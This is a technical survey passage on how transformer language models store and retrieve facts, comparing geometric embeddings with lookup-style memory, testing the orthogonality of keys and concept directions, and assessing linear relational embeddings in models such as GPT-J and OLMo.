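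A lack of room for a lookup does not seem to explain the geometry, because on small graphs the same networks learned every link with frozen embeddings and a single trainable layer. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common ways to discourage memorising.

Lookup also seems easier for training to find than the geometry. In a wide network with frozen embeddings, a lookup formed in two training steps, while the geometry took 100 to 200 steps in the version with trainable embeddings. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the lookup was trained with a learning rate at least ten times higher, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain.

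The last is that geometry is more compact, which needn't be true for sparse graphs. A lookup can store a cycle of 1,024 nodes by listing each node's successor, which takes 10 bits per node, or 10,240 in total. Placing the nodes in a plane with 512 possible values per coordinate takes 18,432 bits. If we compare the size of the weights instead, the two kinds of storage differ by at most a factor of 2.

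For a partial explanation, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network, a basic version of the graph-embedding method Node2Vec. It uses one embedding table for both input and output, with nothing in between. Its scores are the dot products eᵥ · eᵤ, so it can't store an ordinary lookup.

The explanation uses the graph's adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The ℓ-th power of A gives the number of ℓ-step routes between any two nodes. Raising A to a power raises its eigenvalues to the same power, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate as the power grows. Embeddings built from these few eigenvectors therefore reflect long-range structure, although the training data contain only single links. For a cycle, two of these eigenvectors are enough to place the nodes on a circle.

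Training turns out to favour these eigenvectors. Let V be the embedding table, with one row per node, and let P contain the probabilities that the network assigns to each possible neighbour. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the number of links each node has, so that D⁻¹A contains the correct probabilities. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes V by ηCV, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

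At the start, the network mostly predicts that each node is its own neighbour, so P is close to the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of C are then negative or zero. Embedding components with negative eigenvalues shrink, and those that vary sharply from node to node shrink fastest. As the embeddings of different nodes become more alike, P spreads out and the eigenvalues of C rise. The eigenvalues of the smoothest components reach zero first, so these components stop shrinking while the others fade away. In the experiments, this happened even when the embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than there were nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only a partial proof and don't know exactly which solution training reaches.

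The simple network can't store a lookup, so studying it doesn't explain why a deeper network that could use either a lookup or geometry ends up using geometry. The simple network's embeddings were also tidier than those of the transformers, which led Noroozizadeh and colleagues to conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

### When no geometry appears

A network can still learn to store facts by lookup rather than geometrically if its embeddings start out large and training is slow. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 512-dimensional network on a 15-node cycle and tested whether the embeddings alone, given only a sign and a scale for each direction, could rank every neighbour above every other node. With small initial embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01, they could, by a margin of 7.87. With initial values of about 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the margin was −0.75,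 meaning the ranking failed, and the embeddings stayed nearly orthogonal, as the idealised models assume. From the same large starting values, a much higher learning rate or strong weight decay made the solution more geometric.

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found several kinds of graph for which geometry seems to be missing. They trained small transformers to name a successor of each node in 60-node graphs, which the models did almost perfectly. The rank correlation between graph distances and distances between the final-layer vectors was 0.63 for small-world graphs, which combine local links with a few random long-range ones, but only 0.04 for chains and cycles. Reddy and colleagues conclude that geometry appears when the graph and the task leave few nodes interchangeable.

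The figure for cycles is weak evidence, because their links run in one direction only. If B is 10 steps after A, then A is 50 steps after B, but the distance between their vectors is the same both ways. Even a perfect circle would therefore show zero correlation between steps and vector distance over all ordered pairs. Chains don't have this problem, and Reddy and colleagues report that the pattern also holds with undirected distances. Their test could still miss the zigzag arrangement that Noroozizadeh and colleagues often saw, where neighbours lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together. The two groups may therefore disagree partly about what counts as a geometry. Still, perfect recall alone doesn't show that a model's embeddings reflect the distances between its facts.

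### Subjects as sums of their attributes

Most facts include a relation, which links in a graph leave out. Ravfogel and colleagues study N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs the subjects at random with the same N possible answers. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all NR facts with embeddings of only 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions.

In their construction, each answer has a code of 6 log₂ N numbers, each 1 or −1, and a subject's embedding lists the codes of its R answers one after another. If the relations are "born in" and "died in", Karl Marx's embedding is the code for Trier, then the code for London, then a 0. The embedding of "died in" is all zeros except for a 2 at the end, because it is relation number 2. Attention adds the two embeddings, and the MLP has to pick out the second code.

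It does this with the function [x]₊, which sets negative numbers to zero. From a number v in block ℓ, the MLP computes

[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊, where f = 2|j − ℓ| and j is the number of the relation.

In the block for "died in", f is 0 and the result is v, so the code for London passes through unchanged. In the block for "born in", f is 2. Since v is 1 or −1, both terms are zero and the code for Trier disappears. The sum of the blocks is therefore the code for London. The same question ended in a tie when attention stored the facts by adding up sets of answers. Here the relation selects one of the subject's answers, so it doesn't matter that other people were born in London.

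This construction stores all the facts in the embedding table. The MLP needs only about R log N hidden units and would work equally well for any other set of N subjects and R relations. The table has N rows of about 6R log₂ N numbers, so its size grows as NR log N, roughly as the number of parameters does in the best lookup constructions. Learned embeddings still need the minimum number of bits that random facts require, but they save computation by moving the storage from weights that the model multiplies at every token to a table from which it reads one row at a time.

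Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with N = 4,096. With 16 relations, or 65,536 facts, learned embeddings gave 99% recall at 64 dimensions and perfect recall at 128. Frozen random embeddings gave only 55% recall at 256 dimensions and needed 512 for perfect recall. The construction would use 1,153 dimensions, so the trained models encoded the facts much more densely.

The size of the MLP is further evidence that the facts moved. At 128 dimensions, its two matrices have about 131,000 weights, while the facts contain about 690,000 bits. Storing all the facts there would require more than 5 bits per weight, higher than any rate measured in trained models, so most of them must be somewhere else. The frozen model at 512 dimensions has 16 times as many MLP weights, but only about 3.5 times as many trained parameters in total, including the output table (4.2 million against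 1.2 million).

As the number of subjects grows, frozen embeddings need increasingly more dimensions than learned ones. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed R at 8 and searched for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy, for N from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, this minimum grew in proportion to log N. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to N when the MLP had 64 hidden units, and to √N when the MLP's width was four times the dimension. The frozen results fit the earlier finding that an MLP's parameter count has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

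### Replacing the facts without retraining the MLP

If the MLP only selects, it should also work for facts that were not in its training data. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues first fitted one linear map per relation to predict a subject's answer from its embedding. These maps were nearly perfect on held-out subjects whenever the model had enough dimensions, so the trained embeddings contain the sum of attributes that the theory describes. They then drew new random facts, worked out which embeddings the maps would decode into the new answers, and put those embeddings into the model without changing anything else. The frozen MLP gave the correct answer for a substantial share of the new facts. In models trained with frozen random embeddings, the same procedure gave results close to chance.

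This result is hard to explain with a lookup account, because an MLP that stored the old facts would have no way to produce the new ones. The result is also stronger evidence than the linear maps alone, which only show that the information is present in the embeddings.

Geometric memory also leads to a different kind of mistake. When the embeddings have too few dimensions, the codes of a subject's answers overlap and the MLP can't separate them cleanly, so the model should often return an answer for the right subject but the wrong relation. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of errors were of this kind, compared with the 0.37% expected if errors were random. At 48 dimensions, the correct answer received 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's 15 other answers together received 34%.

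Models with frozen embeddings made the same mistake less often. It accounted for 39% of their errors, compared with 84% for models with learned embeddings, at similar accuracies of 55% and 59%. Since 39% is still far above chance, such errors alone don't show that a model's memory is geometric.

In the range where the theory fits best, only about 3% of these mistakes were the correct relation's answer for one of the ten most similar subjects. They therefore don't fit Ravfogel and colleagues' comparison to a language model that confuses one capital city with another, since that model would be answering the right relation for the wrong subject. The comparison fails partly because all relations in the experiment share one pool of answers. A real model seems most likely to confuse a subject's own attributes when the relations share answers, as place of birth and place of death do.

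### Questions that combine several facts

Some questions require a chain of facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". If there are R relations, chains of k of them can lead from one subject to up to Rᵏ answers. Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways to answer such questions in a single pass through k layers. The MLPs can act as lookup tables with about NR hidden units each, or the subject's embedding can hold the answers to every chain, which takes on the order of Rᵏ log N dimensions. They also prove that the embeddings and the other weights can't both be small, although their lower bound leaves a gap for embeddings of intermediate size.

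Chain of thought, in which the model writes out the intermediate answers, removes this trade-off. Once the model has written the wife's name, it can look up her embedding in the table and only has to answer a question about a single fact. This takes only one layer and about R log N + k dimensions. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, 256 dimensions and learned embeddings, models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect even with 16 relations and chains of four. Without the intermediate steps, accuracy dropped sharply as the chains got longer or the number of relations increased.

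This is compatible with the path-star result, where transformers managed a long chain without writing anything down. A path-star graph has a simple overall structure, and one direction per path summarises everything the model needs. Random relations have no such summary, and with 16 relations and chains of four, each subject can have up to 65,536 different answers. Geometric memory therefore makes multi-step questions easy only when a few dimensions can capture how the facts fit together.

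### What remains for lookup

In an earlier study, *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues describe a case in which fixed embeddings are enough. They began by observing that GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but switches to "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. This suggested to them that each word in a prompt acts as a clue that makes related answers more likely.

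In the synthetic version of the task, each token stands for one combination of values for m yes-or-no concepts, so there are 2ᵐ tokens. The prompt's tokens are sampled at random, and tokens that match the answer on more concepts are more likely to appear. A one-layer transformer solves the task by averaging the prompt with attention and then using the value matrix as an associative memory. With orthogonal embeddings, this matrix can be a sum of outer products that links each answer to the tokens that differ from it in exactly one concept.

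Jiang and colleagues' model recalled well with embeddings frozen at random values when the embeddings had more dimensions than there were tokens. With fewer dimensions, the embeddings had to be trained for the model to recall well. The dot product of two different tokens' trained embeddings then fell roughly linearly with the number of concepts on which the tokens differed. Embeddings with this pattern need few dimensions. If each embedding's dot product with itself also followed the pattern, the embeddings of the 256 tokens for m = 8 would fit into 10 dimensions.

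Noroozizadeh and colleagues object to the suggestion that structure matters only when dimensions are scarce, because they also saw geometry in very wide networks. Both findings can be true, since Jiang and colleagues showed only that a wide model can do their task without trained embeddings. The embeddings might still become structured if the model were free to change them. Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so both accounts imply that training should produce some structure in their embeddings.

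The best argument for the lookup view is that many facts and many layers don't allow the freedom that geometric memory needs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues themselves accept that lookup is enough to explain how transformers handle unrelated facts. And the capacity results for fixed embeddings apply in full to a layer that has to store random facts about vectors it can't reshape, such as an MLP whose inputs come from frozen earlier layers.

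Another problem with storing attributes in the embedding table is that it has no row for a name split into several tokens, as "Marie Curie" may be. The embedding of "Marie" can't list the attributes of everyone called Marie, so some layer has to recognise the full name and add the right attributes, which for unrelated facts is a lookup. Later layers could then treat the resulting vector as a sum of attributes and select from it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that structured vectors may form in the middle layers for this reason, and their probes of pretrained models found attributes easier to read there than in the input embeddings.

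This division of labour would also fit what Geva and colleagues saw in GPT-2, where early MLPs add many attributes to the subject's vector and attention later extracts one. The early MLPs would then still need enough parameters to store the facts, so learned embeddings would save few parameters there. The theory of geometric memory would instead apply to the number of attributes the enriched vector can carry. With 4,096 dimensions and a million possible answers per relation, the construction of Ravfogel and colleagues fits 34 relations. If real models packed attributes as densely as the models trained with 4,096 subjects, the vector could hold about 300 relations, provided it held nothing else.

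## Measuring whether directions in a real model are orthogonal

If a layer of a pretrained model looks up facts about full names, its crosstalk depends on how much the names' keys overlap. Most of the idealised models assume that the keys overlap no more than random vectors do. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring angles in a real model, but the result depends on which vectors they compare, how they measure the angle and how much overlap they count as small.

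### Cosines and their random baseline

A researcher first picks a set of vectors, such as the keys entering an MLP's second matrix at the last token of 1,000 different subjects. The researcher then chooses an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors, which can be the plain dot product or a version that whitens the vectors first. The last step is to compute the cosine between every pair and compare the results with those for random vectors.

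The cosine between a fixed direction and a random unit vector is the vector's component along that direction. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Random cosines average zero, so their standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 0.016, and about 95% of random cosines lie between −0.03 and 0.03. Only about one random pair in 700 has a cosine of at least 0.05 in size, although a cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87°.

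Here d is the number of dimensions in the vectors being compared, which can differ within one model. In GPT-2 XL, keys have four times as many dimensions as hidden states, so the standard deviation is 0.0125 for keys and 0.025 for hidden states.

### What centring and whitening change

Vectors in a real model often have a nonzero mean, which raises all their cosines. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common vector of length m and an individual part of length 1, with the common vector and all the individual parts orthogonal to one another. Every pair then has a cosine of m²/(m² + 1), whatever the number of dimensions. This is 0.1 if the common vector is a third as long as the individual part, and 0.5 if they are equally long.

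MLP keys are likely to share a nonzero mean because of the nonlinearity. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, no two keys can have a negative cosine. If the inputs were independent standard Gaussians, two unrelated keys would have a cosine of about 0.32 with ReLU, or 0.19 with GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses. Real inputs have a different distribution, but the example shows that 1/√d can be the wrong baseline even for unrelated keys.

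Centring (subtracting the mean from every vector) removes this effect. But an outer-product memory multiplies the uncentred keys, so the overlap from a shared mean causes real crosstalk. This crosstalk adds the same mixture of stored values to every output, which favours the same answers for every query. A better matrix can avoid this by mapping one direction to zero. Raw cosines are therefore relevant to the outer-product rule, while centred cosines are more relevant to the best possible matrix.

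Uneven spread leaves the average cosine at zero but makes individual cosines larger in magnitude, nearly three times as large in the earlier example of uneven keys. Whitening corrects for this and gives the overlap that matters in a least-squares memory.

However, whitening can also produce orthogonality by itself. If a researcher centres 1,000 linearly independent keys in 4,096 dimensions and whitens them with their own covariance, every pair will have a cosine of about −0.001, whatever the keys encode. With more vectors than dimensions, whitening no longer fixes each cosine, but it still fixes their typical size. For n whitened vectors of equal length in d dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is √(1/d − 1/n), which is close to the value for random vectors when n is large. A small typical cosine after whitening is therefore not evidence about the model, and only the pattern of which pairs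 have larger cosines can be informative.

### Keys of subjects and of random tokens

*How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) measured angles between the keys of the second MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. A linear memory needs nearly orthogonal keys to keep crosstalk low. The keys of randomly chosen tokens were fairly close to orthogonal, but those of the subject tokens used in factual recall were significantly less so.

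This is a problem for anyone who checks the assumption on random tokens and then applies the theory to facts, because the facts are stored under the subjects' keys. Suppose, for example, that subject keys in GPT-2 XL typically overlapped by 0.05, with random signs, instead of 0.0125. Crosstalk under the outer-product rule would be four times as large, and the rule could store only about a sixteenth as many facts. The best matrix might lose much less capacity, since it can compensate for uneven spread.

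Gupta and colleagues conclude that edits to one fact may have unintended effects on related knowledge. How serious this is depends on why the subjects' keys overlap. They may all contain a component that marks the end of a name, which a good matrix could map to zero. Or similar subjects may have similar keys, so that France overlaps with Germany far more than with Karl Marx. The errors would then mainly affect similar subjects, and mapping a single direction to zero wouldn't remove them. Centring the keys on the average subject, rather than the average token, would help distinguish these cases.

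### Concepts under a "causal" inner product

The right inner product for unembeddings is less clear. If we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every final hidden state by the inverse of Aᵀ, the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between unembeddings can change. The predictions alone therefore don't determine which concepts are orthogonal.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) use what they call a causal inner product, which makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of each other, such as a person's sex and the language of the text. In practice, they centre the unembeddings and whiten them using their covariance over the whole vocabulary.

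They then prove a result about hierarchies. Moving a hidden state in the "animal" direction should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. If vectors with this property exist, the "animal" vector must be orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. The "mammal" and "bird" vectors should not be orthogonal to each other, because both contain the "animal" vector.

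Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. As predicted, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero. In one intervention, they added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the hidden state. The log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But that second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so the odds for individual pairs often shifted noticeably.

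Critics replied that these right angles appear almost everywhere. They repeated the analysis with emotions, categories of unrelated objects and an untrained unembedding matrix, and found much the same geometry. Joy was nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

For example, suppose four words have orthogonal vectors of length 1, as they might after whitening. Call all four "animals" and the first two "mammals", and represent each category by the average of its words' vectors. The "animal" vector is then (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the "mammal" vector is (½, ½, 0, 0). Their difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly orthogonal to the "animal" vector. The same result holds for any four words with such vectors, because it follows from putting one category inside the other.

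Park and colleagues included controls for such effects. In one, they replaced the parent with a random category, and the cosine was far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial, and the example supports their view. If the "parent" is instead the average of four other words, its cosine with the difference is −0.58, even though the words in the example have no meaning.

In a much stronger control, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the cosine moved to about −0.2, but with the real unembeddings it stayed near zero. The shuffled result is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. For averages of orthogonal word vectors, with twice as many words in the parent as in the child, the cosine would be −0.24. The real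 unembeddings of a category's words must therefore share something that appears in different samples of the category.

So the critics are right that near-zero cosines are weak evidence, but the real unembeddings do contain semantic structure. The best evidence for it is that sibling categories such as mammals and birds had similar vectors in the real model but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling. The 70% test shows that animal words share a component, but not that training placed the remaining "mammal" component at a right angle to it, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal.

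*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) suggests a simpler origin for the hierarchy. Words close together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart prove that, under mild conditions, the main directions of the resulting word embeddings first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in word2vec, a much simpler word-embedding method, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. The hierarchy is therefore real, but it doesn't require a special mechanism that keeps concepts exactly orthogonal.

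Near-orthogonality is also poor evidence that two concepts are independent. In simulations with enough dimensions, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a simplified model tended to learn nearly orthogonal representations regardless of the dependencies between concepts. Yet *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign of approximate separability. Such values are weak evidence of separability unless they are compared with those for random concepts.

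None of this establishes the geometry of MLP keys. Park and colleagues state that their whitening method works only for the final layer, but the proposed fact memories are mostly in earlier layers.

### Orthogonal subspaces for independent factors

A better test of whether training produces orthogonality uses data whose independent parts are known in advance. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five independent hidden processes. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, and the training data did not mark the separate parts. To predict well, the model must track its uncertainty about each process, which takes two dimensions per process. Representing the processes separately takes 10 dimensions in total, while representing all their combinations jointly takes 242.

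After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the hidden states. To find each process's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied that process's outputs while keeping the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. Random planes in the model's 120 dimensions would also overlap little, but the five subspaces overlapped substantially in the untrained model, which is good evidence that training separated them. Models with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint representation, gave similar results.

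The directions within one process's subspace were not orthogonal, and their angles reflected how similar the predictions were. Even in this favourable case, orthogonality held between independent factors but not between all the states the model had to distinguish. Different countries may be more like states of one factor than separate factors, so the result gives little reason to expect their keys to be orthogonal.

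Orthogonality is less clear in pretrained models. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tested ten models on documents that switched between English and German and, on a separate schedule, between two topics. The paper estimated one plane in the hidden states for the number of sentences since the last language switch, and another for the number since the last topic change. Two planes have two angles between them, and the smaller averaged 53.9°, compared with 79.7° for unrelated planes in the same 100-dimensional representation. The baseline is below 90° because it also uses the smaller angle.

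Despite this overlap, the two variables were largely separable. A linear decoder read the language variable, which had three possible values, with 89.7% accuracy (chance was 33%). After Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed the language plane and retrained the decoder, accuracy fell to 42.6%. Removing the topic plane instead left accuracy at 88.8%. Whitening the variation within each class reduced the overlap between the planes, which suggests that part of the overlap came from uneven variation common to both.

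Garg and colleagues show that probes can read features accurately even when the features' directions overlap heavily. They add one shared vector to every feature's direction and a different one to every probe. If the vector added to the features is three times as long as the original direction, any two features' directions have a cosine of about 0.9. The probes still work because the two shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to everything else. This construction requires long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the probes are accurate, the directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

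### Requirements for a valid test

A test of whether a model's facts interfere with each other should meet the following requirements.

- The vectors should come from the layer, token position and kind of input that the conclusion is about. For factual recall, this means subjects in realistic sentences.
- The inner product should match the computation, such as raw dot products for an outer-product memory. If the test uses whitening, the covariance should come from a separate sample with many more vectors than dimensions.
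- The baseline should go through the same steps as the real data. Depending on the claim, it could use shuffled labels, made-up categories with the same sizes and overlaps, or an untrained network. The value 1/√d is enough only for centred, evenly spread vectors.
- The results should include the largest cosines as well as the average. If each of 1,000 subjects had five close neighbours with a cosine of 0.8, these would raise the average by only 0.004, but they could cause most of the errors.
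- The test should include pairs that ought to be similar, such as the same subject in two sentences. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that the whitened similarity of keys for the same fact can fall to near-random levels after rephrasing, so a low value between two subjects may not show that the model keeps them apart.
- An intervention should check whether the overlap has any effect, for example by removing one direction and measuring what happens to the other variable. It should also measure the model's own output. In Zhang and Marin-Llobet's experiment, shifting a hidden state along the language plane reliably changed what a decoder read, but had no consistent effect specific to that variable on the text the models predicted.

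## Testing whether a real model's relations are linear

The idealised models assume that when the rest of the network reads stored facts, one affine map takes every country to its capital. Researchers fit a map of this kind, called a linear relational embedding (LRE), to a pretrained model for each relation. They usually judge an LRE by its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which it gives the same top answer as the model.

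### Fitting the map

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) introduced the standard procedure. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some early or middle layer, and o is the final-layer hidden state at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". The network computes a function F that turns s into o. F is nonlinear, but any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Its slope there is the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.

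Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian at eight subjects of the same relation. For each one, they put the other seven in front of it as worked examples, so that the model gives the right kind of answer. The map is then

LRE(s) = βWs + b,

where W is the average of the eight Jacobians Jᵢ, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

With β = 1, this is the average of eight tangent approximations. Its output changes too little from one subject to the next. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the real change in o was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. They therefore multiply W by β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, which raised the average faithfulness over all relations from 43% to 59%. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, yet it agreed with the model 17% of the time. An exactly affine F would have the same slope everywhere and need no scaling,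 so even a faithful LRE only approximates what the network computes.

### Large differences between relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, counting only the facts that the model itself got right. In GPT-J, faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the relations. It reached 98% for the comparative forms of adjectives but only 6% for company CEOs, although GPT-J named dozens of CEOs correctly. An LRE fitted to the subject's initial embedding had low faithfulness, which suggests that the early layers have to add the attributes before an affine map can read them. Leaving out W and only adding a constant vector to s also lowered faithfulness.

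*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The table shows the faithfulness of some relations in both models.

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 87.5% |
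| Native language of a person | 30 | 65% | 92% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 58% | 40% |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 36% | 80% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 54% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 7.5% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 5% |

The two columns don't show which model is more linear. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β separately for each relation, using the same subjects they scored, which favours high scores. Some samples are also very small. Fewer than ten countries were left for testing capitals, so 87.5% means seven out of eight.

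### Faults in the score and the data

Papers sometimes define faithfulness differently. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the share of correct answers, so a map that reproduces one of the model's mistakes is marked wrong, whereas the original definition counts this as a success.

Faithfulness can also be high for reasons unrelated to linearity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that if a model gives the same answer for most subjects, a map that always returns that answer will agree with the model most of the time. For example, OLMo-3-7B's LRE scored 92% on the relation between a landmark and its continent. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) excluded this relation because 74% of the answers in the dataset are Antarctica.

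The test also compares only the first token of each answer. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 have names that begin with "University", and OLMo-3-7B gave that token for 54 of 91 people. The map can match the model's first token without identifying anyone's university. In two relations about US presidents, the answers are years, and OLMo's tokeniser puts a separate space token in front of a year. The map and the model both predicted the space, so faithfulness was 100%. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

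The model may also associate a name with the wrong entity. When Rohweder and colleagues read out what OLMo-3-7B associates with the actor Barry Sobel, they got "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they got "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. They recommend that future datasets score complete answers and check which entity the model associates with each name.

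### Frequency in the training data

These faults can't explain why the LRE for CEOs almost always fails. To look for an explanation, Merullo and colleagues counted how often a subject and its answer, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", occurred together in the training text of GPT-J and two OLMo models.

They preferred to measure an LRE by its causality, the success rate of edits based on the map, because early in training faithfulness can be high just from repeated default answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they add W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the hidden state of Miles Davis, where o′ is the final hidden state for a guitarist and o is the one for Miles Davis. In practice, W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse that leaves out the directions in which W is weakest. The edit succeeds if the model's answer changes to the guitar.

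The correlation between causality and the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count was 0.82. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together at least about 1,100 times in GPT-J's training data, 2,000 times in OLMo-7B's and 4,400 times in OLMo-1B's. (The paper's abstract swaps the first two models.) Relations above the threshold had good LREs even early in training, after 41 billion tokens, so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training.

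Accurate recall doesn't require a good LRE. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the LRE's causality was 44%. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

This evidence is correlational, since Merullo and colleagues didn't train models on altered data. The link looks weaker in OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. The two figures differ in model, score and type of correlation, so they don't contradict each other, but the higher correlation may not hold for faithfulness.

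### Models, layers and phrasing

An LRE can also fail because of how researchers fit it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for a short list of answers. The inputs were whole sentences instead of named entities, and the questions covered each sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

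In the middle layers, the probe matched the model's answers on tense and truth with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of at least 0.90 in both models. For language, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. An LRE came close to the probe only on truth. The LRE needed a different prompt, which may explain part of the gap, but an LRE's low faithfulness is still weak evidence that no linear map exists.

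The best layer depended on the question. Language and tense were already readable in early layers, while subjectivity and truth were most readable in the middle ones. Rewording the question about truth, for example as "valid or invalid" instead of "true or false", made little difference in Llama but a substantial one in Gemma, mostly in its earlier layers. Hernandez and colleagues had found that wording had little effect for facts about entities. In GPT-J, four versions of the capital prompt scored between 84% and 87%.

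### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues propose that the differences between relations mostly reflect what the subject's hidden state already contains. To test this, they try to predict faithfulness without using the relation. For France, their entity lens uses the neutral prompt "France is known for". It takes the Jacobians of eight other countries under the same prompt, multiplies each by the difference between France's hidden state and that country's, and averages the results. Scoring this average against the vocabulary ranks tokens by how strongly the model associates them with France in particular. They then look up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked for France's capital.

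The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 5,100 for fathers. Over 28 relations, the rank correlation between this measure and faithfulness was 0.74. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 with any one type of subject left out, and adjusting for how many subjects share an answer raised it slightly. But with the spurious 100% scores for the two year relations, it would have been 0.42, so a few faulty relations can change the result a lot.

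The correlation was also lower in the six other models they tested, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when they added a line break at the start of the prompt. A much simpler method, scoring the hidden state directly against the vocabulary, predicted faithfulness better in that model, with a correlation of 0.79. These results support the general idea more than the particular lens.

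The lens is least accurate when the number of possible answers is very small or very large. An LRE for the gender of a name has only two possible answers, so it can be faithful even if gender is not the name's main association. For fathers and CEOs, where there are very many possible answers, faithfulness was even lower than the lens predicted.

In another experiment, Rohweder and colleagues swapped terms between pairs of LREs. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and for which the model gets both cities right. The LRE for capitals gave the right city for 12 of them. When they kept its constant term but replaced its subject-dependent term, βWs, with the one from the LRE for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The constant term alone never gave the right city. Swaps between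 the LREs for an athlete's sport and position also left most answers intact.

In these pairs, which relation is applied depends mainly on the constant vector, and W seems to pass on much the same information about the subject in both cases. This differs from the idealised picture, where each relation has its own matrix. The experiment covers only two pairs of closely related relations, so W may be more specific to the relation for other relations.

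### Probes of five pretrained models

If a subject's vector is the sum of its attributes, one linear map per relation should be able to read each attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this prediction on five pretrained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained an affine probe to map the hidden state at the subject's last token to the unembedding of the answer's first token. They then tested each probe on held-out subjects by ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to the probe's output.

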